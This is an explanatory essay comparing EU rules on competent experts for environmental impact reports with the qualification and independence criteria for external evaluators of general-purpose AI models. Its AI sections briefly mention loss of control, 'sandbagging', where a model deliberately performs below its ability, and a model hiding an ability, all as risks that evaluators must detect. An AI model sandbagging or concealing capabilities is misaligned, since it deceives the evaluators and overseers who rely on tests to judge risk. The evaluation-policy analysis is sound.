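# Competent experts for environmental impact reports and independent external evaluators of general-purpose AI models

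## What the two regimes require and who does the work

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) examines how a construction project or other intervention in the landscape, such as mining, is likely to affect the environment before a public body decides whether to allow it. In the European Union, the project's developer must supply a written report on those effects and, since a 2014 reform, ensure that competent experts prepare it. Much newer EU rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. Companies that offer the most advanced of these models in the EU must test them for serious risks, and most of the leading companies have signed a code of practice under which independent outsiders also test the models. In both fields, the party under scrutiny picks the expert. Somebody else may then have to judge whether it chose well, and the two regimes provide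 rather different grounds for that judgment.

### How an EIA works

The rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), usually called the EIA Directive. A directive binds the Member States, which write it into national law, so the details differ by country. Some kinds of project always need an assessment, and Member States decide whether others need one, case by case or by setting thresholds.

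Under the Directive, the developer is whoever applies for permission for a project, such as a company that wants to open a large quarry, or a public authority that starts a project of its own. The developer prepares and submits the EIA report. At a minimum, the report describes the project, its likely significant effects on the environment, the measures planned to avoid, reduce or offset the harmful effects, and the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, with the main reasons for its choice. It also contains a non-technical summary and any other information Annex IV of the Directive requires for that type of project. "Environment" here includes human health, biodiversity, soil, water, air, climate, cultural heritage and landscape. The developer can ask in advance for an official opinion on the report's scope and level of detail, and if it receives one, it must base the report on that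 opinion.

The report then goes to the competent authority, the public body that the Member State has put in charge. "Competent" here means having the legal power to decide, whereas a competent expert is someone with the necessary skill. Other public bodies with environmental responsibilities give their views, and the public has at least 30 days to comment. The authority examines the report and the comments, reaches a "reasoned conclusion" on the project's significant effects, and builds that conclusion into its decision on whether to grant the consent that the quarry needs to open.

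### The three parts of Article 5(3)

None of these steps guarantees that the report is any good. The developer wants its consent, and the report is the developer's own. The EU legislature took this up in the European Union's *Directive 2014/52/EU* (2014), an amendment meant to strengthen the quality of the whole procedure. Among other changes it inserted a new Article 5(3), whose stated purpose is the "completeness and quality" of the EIA report. It has three parts:

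- (a) The developer has to ensure that the report "is prepared by competent experts".
- (b) The competent authority has to have "sufficient expertise" to examine the report, or access to such expertise as necessary.
- (c) Where necessary, the authority has to ask the developer for supplementary information, provided that it is "directly relevant to reaching the reasoned conclusion".

Part (a) places a duty on the developer and none on the experts. Its wording does not require the experts to come from outside the developer or to be independent of it. The Directive also does not define a competent expert. Recital 33 of the 2014 amendment adds that experts should be "qualified and competent" and that the authority's expertise should be in the relevant field of the project. However, a recital is an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, and it helps in interpreting them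 but creates no duty of its own. The test of competence has therefore been left largely to national law and practice.

Part (b) gives part (a) some practical force. An authority with no access to anyone who understands groundwater cannot tell whether the groundwater chapter of the quarry report is sound, and will not know what to ask for under part (c). Part (c) both allows and requires the authority to ask the developer for missing information that it needs for its conclusion, but the authority cannot use it to collect other material.

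### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every Member State. Its heaviest duties for models fall on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly those so capable that their failures or misuse could do harm across the whole EU market or to society at large. In practice, the first test is how much computation was used in training. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs), a threshold the Commission is now reviewing.

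Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. All of these duties fall on the providers, and the article does not require them to bring in anyone from outside.

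The preamble does mention outside testers. The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers should perform the necessary evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, and should do adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The "or" makes testing only with the provider's own staff one of the two options, and "as appropriate" loosens the expectation further.

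### Where the expectation of outside testing comes from

The firm expectation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process led by the AI Office. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, deals with outside testing, and "the Code" below means that chapter. A company that signs it is a Signatory. Appendix 3.5 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, provides that Signatories will have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". The Code therefore expects both kinds of testing, whereas the recital joins them with "or". This expectation does not apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if the Signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and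 failed to appoint any.

The first draft already went beyond the Act in this way. The Decoder noted in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits. The draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester, alongside suitable third parties. The final appendix no longer names the AI Office in that role. A Signatory has to find its evaluators on the open market, which is one reason their qualifications and scarcity matter so much.

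The commitment attaches to each systemic risk separately. Every Signatory has to assess four of them, which the Code calls specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
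- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, where the targets are large populations or decision-makers with a great deal at stake.

A Signatory also has to look for further systemic risks that its model might pose. Whoever appoints evaluators therefore has to consider the expertise each risk requires. A team of virologists may be an excellent choice for the biological part of the first risk but of no use for the fourth, just as a good ecologist cannot write the noise chapter of a quarry report.

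### The legal status of the Code

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the Member States sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same obligations. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as a co-regulatory instrument, which seems about right because the regulator uses this voluntary text as its reference.

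Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's first objective that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signing still gives providers an easier path. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites Commission guidelines under which Signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

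A Signatory that skips outside testing without meeting an exception has broken its own commitment and weakened its claim to comply with Article 55. A provider that never signed has made no such commitment, and neither Article 55 nor recital 114 obliges it to use outsiders. If it tests only internally, it would have to persuade the AI Office that this was adequate for its model, and the Act leaves open whether that argument would succeed. Under the EIA rule, a developer has no choice about whether Article 5(3)(a), as enacted in its country's law, applies to its report.

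The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent provider that has not signed. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk, so a signature by itself does not show that a company has to find external evaluators.

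The Code's text dates from 10 July 2025, and the Commission's page on the Code mentions no revision since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the signatories and the AI Office discussed how to apply the existing measures at their joint taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. Commentators at artificialintelligenceact.eu had urged the Commission to announce a regular review, perhaps every two years.

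The Act, on the other hand, was amended by the AI Omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its most significant effect, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), is to postpone obligations for many high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. In May, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, Christoph found that it left the AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers intact.

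Those powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. They include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so anyone judging an appointment first needs to know when the model was released.

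### Who corresponds to whom

The table sets the roles side by side. The right-hand column describes a provider that has signed the Code.

| Role or step | EIA Directive | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Party that wants to go ahead | Developer | Provider |
| People who do the assessment for that party | Competent experts | Internal evaluation team |
| Second tester from outside | No equivalent | Independent external evaluator, with two exceptions |
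| Main document | EIA report | Model Report |
| Public body that examines it | Competent authority | AI Office |
| When that body receives it | Before it decides on consent | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Public consultation | At least 30 days, before the decision | None required before release |
| Who decides whether to go ahead | Competent authority | Provider |

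The competent expert's closest AI counterpart is the provider's internal evaluation team, not the external evaluator. Developers commonly hire a consultancy to write the EIA report, so the competent expert, like the external evaluator, tends to come from another firm. But the consultancy works for the developer, and its report is the developer's own submission, just as the internal team's results go into the provider's own Model Report. Both produce the first assessment on behalf of the party that wants to proceed. Competent experts, however, prepare the whole EIA report, whereas an evaluation team runs tests and the provider may have other people write up the risks and the reasons for release.

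The external evaluator is a second tester, who must be independent of the provider. The Directive has no equivalent role. The closest is an outside specialist whom a competent authority consults in order to have "sufficient expertise" under Article 5(3)(b). That specialist serves the authority and mainly reads a report written by someone else, while an external evaluator works with the model itself, by arrangement with the provider. Experience with competent experts can therefore help in deciding how to judge skill, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a second test is worth having or how to keep it independent.

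The competent authority corresponds to the AI Office, but the AI Office does not give consent before a model is released. If the quarry report is poor, the authority can demand more information and withhold consent, and the quarry stays shut in the meantime. Under the Code, the provider itself decides whether the systemic risks are acceptable and may proceed if it finds that they are. The Code requires the Model Report to reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market (Samwald et al.). The provider may deliver it up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office can intervene afterwards, and can even have a model withdrawn, but people may already be using it by then.

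This mismatch affects every comparison between the two regimes. An authority can catch a badly chosen competent expert before construction begins, whereas only the provider that chose an evaluator is certain to have reviewed that choice before the model is released.

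## Judging whether an EIA report was prepared by competent experts

An authority needs a standard of competence to identify a badly chosen expert. The EIA Directive does not set one, so anyone judging an appointment must assemble one from the recitals, the drafting history, national law and professional practice.

### What recital 33 adds

The closest thing to a definition is the phrase "qualified and competent" in recital 33 of the European Union's 2014 amendment. Article 5(3)(a) says only "competent". The recital's wording suggests that a qualification is not enough by itself, which is sensible, since an ecologist with a doctorate may never have surveyed a bird of prey. It is less clear whether the wording also rules out a skilled person without formal qualifications, because a recital cannot add a condition that the article leaves out. The recital also applies to all experts "involved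 in the preparation" of a report, which suggests considering everyone who does the work, not only the person named on the cover.

According to the recital, the authority's expertise has to be in the relevant field, but no matching phrase covers the developer's experts. The better reading is still that each expert must be competent for the part of the report that he or she prepares, although this is an interpretation and is not explicit in the text. It would be odd if a soil scientist could write the noise chapter, and an author from the wrong field is unlikely to deliver the "complete and of sufficiently high quality" data called for in Recital 32.

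### How "accredited" became "competent"

The wording is vague because the EU legislature rejected more precise wording. The Commission proposed revising the Directive in October 2012, after its impact assessment found that the existing law lacked provisions to ensure the quality of the information. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), either the developer would use "accredited and technically competent experts" to prepare the report, or the authority would use such experts, or a committee of national experts, to verify it. Experts who had helped the authority set the report's scope could not prepare the report for the developer.

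Accreditation normally means that a recognised body has checked a person's credentials and listed or licensed that person. The Commission's proposal left qualifications, licensing and disqualification to the Member States, so each country could still have set a different standard. But an outsider could have looked up whether an expert was accredited.

Before environment ministers were due to debate the proposal on 21 March 2013, nine governments sent in written views, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Seven opposed compulsory accreditation: Germany, Cyprus, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and the United Kingdom. Czechia supported it, and Slovakia, which already had a similar system, had no serious objection. These nine were a minority of the Member States, so their views do not show where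 the Council as a whole stood.

Several of the objections were about burden or cost. Latvia expected the burden on institutions and experts to outweigh any improvement in the reports. Finland argued that formally competent experts already drew up almost all assessments, so accreditation would probably raise developers' costs without improving the reports. Neither government gave figures. Finland's argument is still fairly good, because if nearly every author is already formally qualified and some reports are poor anyway, requiring more formal qualifications will not improve them. It also implies that requiring "competent experts" would, on its own, change very little.

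The UK argued that an accreditation scheme would have to cover the many technical disciplines an EIA can involve. It also argued that an expert struck off in one country might go on working in another, and that large developers and authorities that relied on their own staff would have trouble adapting. The point about disciplines is the strongest of these practical objections, since a general licence in EIA doesn't show whether its holder can survey bats. But it applies only to a general licence, and the Commission's text would have allowed a country to license experts by discipline.

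Germany and Poland thought that other safeguards were enough. Germany pointed to developers' own experts, specialised planning offices and qualified staff in the authorities. Poland relied on both the requirements that authorities set and competition, which it expected to drive out authors whose reports were useless or needed correcting. Competition will only do this if the authority notices the errors, because a developer in a hurry may prefer a consultancy whose weak reports pass without questions. The Netherlands put independence ahead of accreditation and preferred its own system, in which an independent committee checks finished reports. Cyprus wanted each country to decide for itself.

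According to a note from the Council of the European Union (2013), Commissioner Connie Hedegaard defended accreditation in the European Parliament on 8 October 2013 as a way to improve the reports and make the process more credible to the public. Cristina Gutiérrez-Cortines said that her centre-right EPP group was not against the proposal as a whole, but that replacing "accredited experts" with "competent experts" was key. She warned against rules that would add red tape. The next day the European Parliament (2013) adopted the group's amendment 106, which made that replacement. The amendment also changed the "or" between the two routes to "and", so that the developer would have to use competent experts and the authority would have to get the report verified.

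The final text of April 2014 kept the looser credentials but only part of the tighter checking.

| Point | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2013 | Final text, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's experts | Accredited and technically competent | Competent | Competent |
| Authority's side | Accredited experts or national committees verify the report | Competent experts or national committees verify it, and their names are public | Authority has sufficient expertise, or access to it |
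| Are both needed? | No, either is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Qualifications and licensing | Member States must set the arrangements | Member States must set them, for example on experience | No instruction to Member States |

The last row may matter most in practice. Both earlier versions required each country to decide how to select and disqualify experts. The final Article 5(3) has no such requirement, so a country can copy the word "competent" into its own law without setting rules for either.

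Nobody can plausibly object to an appointment on the ground that EU law requires accreditation, because the legislature considered that requirement and removed it. National law may still require accreditation, since the 2014 amendment leaves Member States free to adopt stricter protective measures. Anyone checking an appointment should therefore start with the law of the country where the project will be located.

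### Registers of experts

Czechia takes the older approach of authorizing individuals to do the work. In its contribution to the 2013 debate, the Czech government told the Council of the European Union that since 1992 the country had had "authorized persons", who could prepare environmental reports and also write expert opinions on reports by others. Where national law reserves the work for people on such a list, the first step is a quick check that the author is on it. An author who is not listed does not meet the legal requirement, regardless of skill.

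Where a country keeps a list of accredited experts, it is worth checking whether the law requires the report's author to be on it. Slovakia used accredited experts for quality control, but its government explained that the law did not explicitly require them to prepare the report, so an unlisted author was not necessarily a problem. Both governments were describing their systems as of 2013, before Article 5(3)(a) existed, so anyone appointing an expert today would need to check the current statute.

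A register entry is good evidence that somebody once checked the expert against general criteria, but little evidence that the expert has kept their knowledge up to date or has ever worked on the kind of effect a particular project will have. An authority in a country with a register still has to check whether the expert's knowledge and experience fit the chapter they wrote.

### England's statement of expertise

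England chose a system of disclosure. Its 2017 planning regulations on EIA implemented the Directive while the UK was still in the EU. They call the EIA report an "environmental statement" and repeat the duty to have competent experts prepare it. As IAQM, the UK's Institute of Air Quality Management, sets out in its position on the issue, the report must also come with a statement from the developer "outlining the relevant expertise or qualifications of such experts". The Directive does not require this statement.

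The statement must come from the developer, who thus vouches for the choice of experts. It must cover "relevant" expertise, which supports the view that competence means competence for the task. But "outlining" requires little detail, and "or" allows a developer to describe experience without listing any qualifications, whereas recital 33 joins "qualified" and "competent" with "and". A developer could probably comply with a few lines per author, but those lines give the authority and any objector a factual claim they can check, which the Directive alone does not.

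The regulations do not define a competent expert either, and IAQM notes that the government's planning guidance does not help. *DCLG ducks definition of competence in EIA*, published by IEMA, the UK's professional body for environmental management and assessment, reported on the communities and local government department's (DCLG) consultation on how it would implement the Directive. EIA practitioners already feared that the missing definition would lead to delays or legal challenges, and Josh Fothergill, who led IEMA's policy work on EIA, saw a significant risk of delays and costs.

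The government answered that the local authority deciding the application should judge whether someone with "sufficient expertise" had prepared the report. This helps because the authority knows the project and can ask for more than a minimum where the effects are serious. But two neighbouring authorities can reach different views of the same consultant, and a developer learns which view applies only after paying for the report. The Directive also uses "sufficient expertise" for what the authority itself must have, and applying the phrase to the developer's experts does not make "competent" any clearer.

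Another IEMA article, *What does the new EIA directive mean by 'competent expert'?*, points out that people who need expert advice are badly placed to verify expertise, because they lack the knowledge they are seeking. A small developer choosing an acoustician and a planning officer who has never read a noise model are both in this position, and will tend to judge by whatever is easy to count, such as years in the job.

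At a July 2018 workshop held by the Institution of Environmental Sciences (IES), a UK professional body, every discussion group raised the point that the relevance of a person's experience to the project matters more than the number of years, according to Ashcroft and Donnan, who summarised the exercise. The IES had surveyed its members in April, and participants wrote down before the workshop what experience or qualifications they would expect for various roles in an EIA. The IES turned the discussions into guidance, *Competence in EIA roles* (2019), which covers the experience and qualifications that can demonstrate competence in different roles.

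This advice comes from members of a profession on how people like themselves should prove their competence, and authorities do not have to follow it. But the finding about relevance is more persuasive than most self-descriptions, because it does not favour the senior members with the most years of experience.

### What the courts have decided

There is little case law to fill the gap. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a collection of rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU, groups the cases on Article 5 under three headings, none of which concerns competent experts: the information that a developer must provide, the alternatives the developer studied, and indirect and cumulative effects.

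The closest ruling, from Ireland, is about the authority's expertise under Article 5(3)(b), not the developer's experts. An objector to the Slane Bypass, a road scheme, argued that the national planning commission, An Coimisiún Pleanála, lacked the expertise to examine the environmental material independently. The High Court rejected the challenge. According to William Fry's *High Court Rejects Slane Bypass Challenge*, a law firm's note on the judgment, the court had "serious doubts" about the commission's expertise on some of the issues, but the objector had not proved the lack of expertise with evidence or shown how it undermined the assessment. He also had not challenged the methods or substance of the assessments in the EIA report, or the expertise behind them.

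The firm observes in the Mondaq copy of its note that objectors have relied more and more on the expertise requirement since the 2014 amendment, so a challenge to a developer's expert may well reach a court before long. The Irish reasoning would apply only in part. The court presumed that a body is competent to perform a task given to it by statute, but no statute gives a private consultant that standing. A developer therefore could not count on the same presumption and would be wise to keep proof of competence on file. The rest of the reasoning seems likely to apply to consultants. An objector has a much better case if they can point to a specific error that a competent author would have avoided, and will probably fail if they merely call the author unqualified.

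### A worked example: a wind farm

Suppose a developer wants to build 20 wind turbines on an upland ridge. Eagles nest nearby, the nearest houses are about a kilometre away, and walkers can see the ridge from a protected landscape. The EIA report has chapters on birds, noise and landscape, each by a different author, and a coordinator has compiled them. The country has no register of experts, but its law requires a statement of expertise, as in England.

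The table gives, for each part of the report, what that statement should contain and one defect that ought to worry the authority.

| Part of the report | What the statement should contain | A defect that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Who planned the surveys, who did the fieldwork and who estimated collisions with the blades; experience with eagles and with wind farms | The author has surveyed only woodland songbirds |
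| Noise | Training in acoustics; experience in measuring background sound at different wind speeds and predicting turbine noise at homes | The author has worked only on noise inside buildings |
| Landscape | Training in landscape assessment; experience in choosing viewpoints and judging visual effects; who made the simulated photographs | A graphics firm made good images, but nobody qualified judged the effects |
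| Whole report | Who coordinated it; experience with EIAs of similar size | Nobody made sure that all chapters assumed the same turbine height and layout |

The coordinator is easy to forget because the phrase "competent experts" suggests specialists. Mondaq's *An EIA co-ordinator point of view in the midst of competent experts* describes the job as having a wide range of responsibilities. One reason the role matters is that the Directive requires an EIA to also cover the interaction between the different environmental factors. On this ridge, moving three turbines away from the houses would reduce the noise but might put them closer to a nest. The acoustician and the ornithologist could each write a faultless chapter without noticing this conflict.

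A poor entry for the bird chapter would describe the author only as a senior ecologist with 20 years' experience, which doesn't show whether she has ever studied eagles. A good entry might state that she has a degree in zoology, led the eagle surveys for four upland wind farms, planned the surveys for this one and ran the collision estimates herself. It would also name the two people who spent the season observing birds at the site, and describe their experience of identifying birds of prey at a distance. This entry is longer but still fits in a short paragraph, and the authority can check every item in it.

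It also helps to put the statement in one place. The law often does not specify a layout. For example, the Scottish Government's *Planning Circular 1/2017* (2017) explains that no statute prescribes the form of an EIA report, although it must be a "single and accessible compilation". A short appendix covering all the authors fits that description better than remarks scattered across chapters.

Some defects do not affect the quality of the report. For example, the acoustician's membership of a professional institute may have lapsed last month, or the statement may give the wrong year for a degree. The developer can correct either. A missing degree may also be harmless if the author has a long record of closely similar work, at least under a rule like England's, which accepts either expertise or qualifications.

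Gaps in expertise deserve attention when the author's field does not match an effect that is likely to be significant. How much they matter depends on the site. Limited landscape experience would be a minor concern for two turbines in a large industrial port, but a serious one for turbines on a ridge overlooking protected scenery. A mismatch between the named author and the person who did the work is serious at any site, because the Directive requires competent experts to prepare the report. If a respected ornithologist signed a chapter that a trainee had researched and written alone, her CV would be very weak evidence that a competent expert prepared it.

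The authority should then read the chapters themselves, which are often better evidence than the statement. It can check them against two rulings in the European Commission's collection. In Holohan, the Court of Justice held that the developer must expressly address the project's significant effects on all the species that its own report identifies. If the bird chapter lists eagles, harriers and curlews as present but analyses only the eagles, any significant effects on the other two are missing, however qualified the chapter's author is. In Abraham (2008), the Court held that an assessment must cover the effects of using the finished project as well as those of building it. A noise chapter that dealt only with construction traffic would omit the noise from the turbines.

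Omissions like these are also the evidence that the objector in the Slane case lacked. A challenge is far stronger if it shows both that the author had no experience of harriers and that the chapter omits them than if it shows only one of these. But if nobody can find a fault in a chapter, an objector will struggle to show that appointing an author with modest credentials did any harm.

The authority's options depend on the type of defect. It can use Article 5(3)(c) to request the missing analysis of harriers, because that analysis bears directly on its conclusion about the project's effects. It probably cannot use the same provision to demand a fuller CV, because a CV is not information about those effects. The English requirement for a statement of expertise gives the authority a separate ground for asking.

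The developer can bring in a better-suited specialist, who should redo the deficient work or at least review the data before taking responsibility for the result. This may take some weeks for noise and landscape. Breeding birds can only be surveyed in season, so a developer who finds out in autumn that the surveyor was not suitably qualified may have to wait until spring to repeat the surveys. The developer should therefore check the ornithologist's record before the first survey.

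## Judging whether an AI evaluator is qualified

A provider looking for an external evaluator has more guidance than a developer looking for an ornithologist, because the Code names credentials that count and sets conditions that every external evaluator must meet. The credentials and the conditions are separate tests, although they appear in neighbouring appendices that partly overlap. Appendix 3.4 covers the people who carry out an evaluation, whoever employs them, while Appendix 3.5 covers the outside person or organisation that the provider appoints.

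### Credentials for evaluation teams

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues, a team that evaluates a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. For cyber offence, the team has to understand both how to test an AI model and how attackers break into networks. The appendix lists three "indicative qualifications":

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
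- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk, provided that the method is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge

"Indicative" means that these are signs of expertise, not requirements. One of them is enough, and somebody with none could still be good at the job. The words "equivalent research or engineering experience" can also cover a gifted engineer without a degree. The Code is more helpful on this point than Recital 33 of the 2014 EIA amendment, which leaves it unclear whether such a person can be a competent expert.

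However, nothing in the list ensures that a team has both technical expertise and domain knowledge, because each item can show either or both. A virologist with a doctorate satisfies the first item even if she has never tested a model. In a team of five such virologists, every member would have a good credential, but the team could not do the work.

The allowance for new fields will probably matter most for loss of control, which few people have studied for long. AI evaluation is also a new occupation. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the job. Strictly requiring three years in the field would exclude capable people, but "directly transferable" can be read generously. A provider that relies on it should say what transfers.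 For example, someone who has investigated air accidents for ten years might know a lot about how complex systems fail, but not how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

All of Appendix 3 applies to external evaluators' tests, and its sentence about qualified teams makes no exception for them. The natural reading is that their teams must also combine technical and domain expertise.

### Conditions for external evaluators

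Appendix 3.5 adds a stricter test. To be "adequately qualified", an external evaluator must meet all of these conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk, and it is technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
- It has appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place.
- It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

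None of the conditions requires a doctorate or a set number of years of experience. The credentials in Appendix 3.4 are useful evidence for the expertise condition but not for security or confidentiality, so a candidate with all of them can still be unqualified. The candidate must also pass a separate test of independence from the provider.

The expertise condition is demanding because the evaluator needs experience of evaluation as well as knowledge of the subject. Under the Code, results should be accurate within the test setting, a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible by others. Signs of this include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping the test questions out of the model's training data, and reading closely what the model did.

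Evaluators also need to be good at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better instructions, better tools or more computing time. The Code expects them to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A provider can learn a lot about these skills from a candidate's past reports, much as an authority can learn more from the bird chapter of an environmental impact report than from the ornithologist's CV.

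The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The Code was published a year earlier and does not refer to this guidance, but a provider could reasonably ask a candidate how its methods compare with it.

The security condition has almost no counterpart in EIA work. An ornithologist may have to keep a nest site secret from egg thieves, but an external evaluator may work with a helpful-only version of a model, which has few or no safety refusals, and may end up with a record of exactly how to misuse it. In "black-box" testing, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) covers how to protect assessments that involve deeper access. Such access generally gives a thief more to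 steal, so protocols that are adequate for one kind of test may be too weak for another.

"Appropriate" does not specify a level of security. One possible standard is the Code's description of a threat from outside attackers who do not work for a state, in which roughly ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code uses this description for the provider's own security, but such attackers would presumably try the evaluator if it held the same material with weaker protection.

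Background checks can also matter. Providers must run them on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this requirement still applies when evaluators are given access under Appendix 3.5. A team that refuses the checks may still be able to do useful work, but only with access that does not expose the parameters.

The confidentiality condition is the easiest to meet because it applies only when the evaluator needs confidential information, and a signature is enough. The provider should be careful about what it asks a candidate to sign, since under Measure 7.4 of the Code evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings. A candidate that agrees to protect trade secrets but refuses to let the provider veto its conclusions has met the condition.

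### The provider explains its own choice

No public body has to approve an evaluator before it starts work. The provider applies the criteria itself and, under Measure 7.4, point 3, must include in the Model Report "an explanation of the choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria". Because the explanation must be based on those criteria, a low price, early availability or a good working relationship is not sufficient. The Code does not specify the criteria. They are probably the three conditions in Appendix 3.5, but it would be prudent to mention the team's credentials under Appendix 3.4 as well.

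The measure is worded for one explanation and one evaluator. But a provider that appoints different evaluators for different risks should explain each choice separately, because the expertise has to be "for the systemic risk".

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that AI safety involves choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The choice of evaluator is a partial exception, because Measure 7.4 requires Signatories to explain it in their Model Reports. But a provider that uses the extra 15 business days for its Model Report can leave the explanation out of its interim report, so the AI Office may not learn why the provider chose an evaluator until about three weeks after the model's release.

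The public may never learn why a provider chose its evaluator. When a provider has to publish a summary of its Model Report, the Code requires the summary to cover the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations, but not the reasons for choosing an evaluator. In England, by contrast, a statement of the experts' qualifications comes with the environmental statement, and an objector can read both.

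The AI Office can ask for more, and Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show on request that they followed the Code. A short note comparing the candidates, written when the Signatory chooses an evaluator, would be much more convincing than an account written after the AI Office asks.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

So far, each provider has had to decide for itself what "significant" expertise and "appropriate" security mean. The AI Office wants to make this more uniform. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, says that the AI Office aims to develop a method for scoring external evaluators and to disclose at least part of it. The scores would cover qualification and independence. Evaluators should have domain expertise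 and the evaluation skills needed for systemic risk assessment, and they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people who had conducted in-depth evaluations or had a strong record of writing about how to govern such evaluations. Its examples of evaluation work included red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help. It also mentioned white-box evaluations, in which testers can look inside the model.

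Participants gave positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. Financial independence is likely to be difficult to score, since an evaluator that charges for its work is paid by the company it is judging, and the criteria must specify how much of that income is too much. The AI Office replied during the workshop and then in a written report, which it published with the October announcement.

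People who run evaluations know best what the work requires, so it made sense to consult them, but they also have an interest in the result. A group with many published papers would benefit from a system that rewarded publications, and a firm with a secure laboratory would benefit from one that put security first. The AI Office chose the participants for their experience in the field, so some probably work for organisations that it would later score.

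According to the Commission, the report expresses the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. A provider should therefore use the report as a guide to what the AI Office is likely to look for, and record which version it relied on. Ignoring the report would be unwise, because the Code's recitals say that the Code is to be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. A finished scoring system could thus change what "adequately qualified" means in practice without any amendment to the Code.

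The proposal concerns only evaluators that providers engage. The call for participants explicitly excluded the scientific panel that advises the Commission and the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations.

### A worked example: testing for cyber offence

Suppose a provider is about to release a new model and needs an external evaluator for cyber offence. The Code's description of this risk includes finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, using that code in real operations and running attacks at scale. It also distinguishes making attacks much easier for beginners from making attacks much more damaging. A good evaluation would therefore test both what the model can do on its own and how much it helps people with little skill.

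Three candidates apply, all of them invented, and all of them independent of the provider:

- The university group has two professors and five doctoral students. Other researchers around the world use its test, in which AI models try to break into practice systems.
- The security firm has 40 staff who break into the networks of banks and power companies, with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It has never evaluated an AI model.
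- The non-profit has six staff. It has tested four earlier models for cyber offence, and two of its people used to work in network security.

| Criterion | University group | Security firm | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
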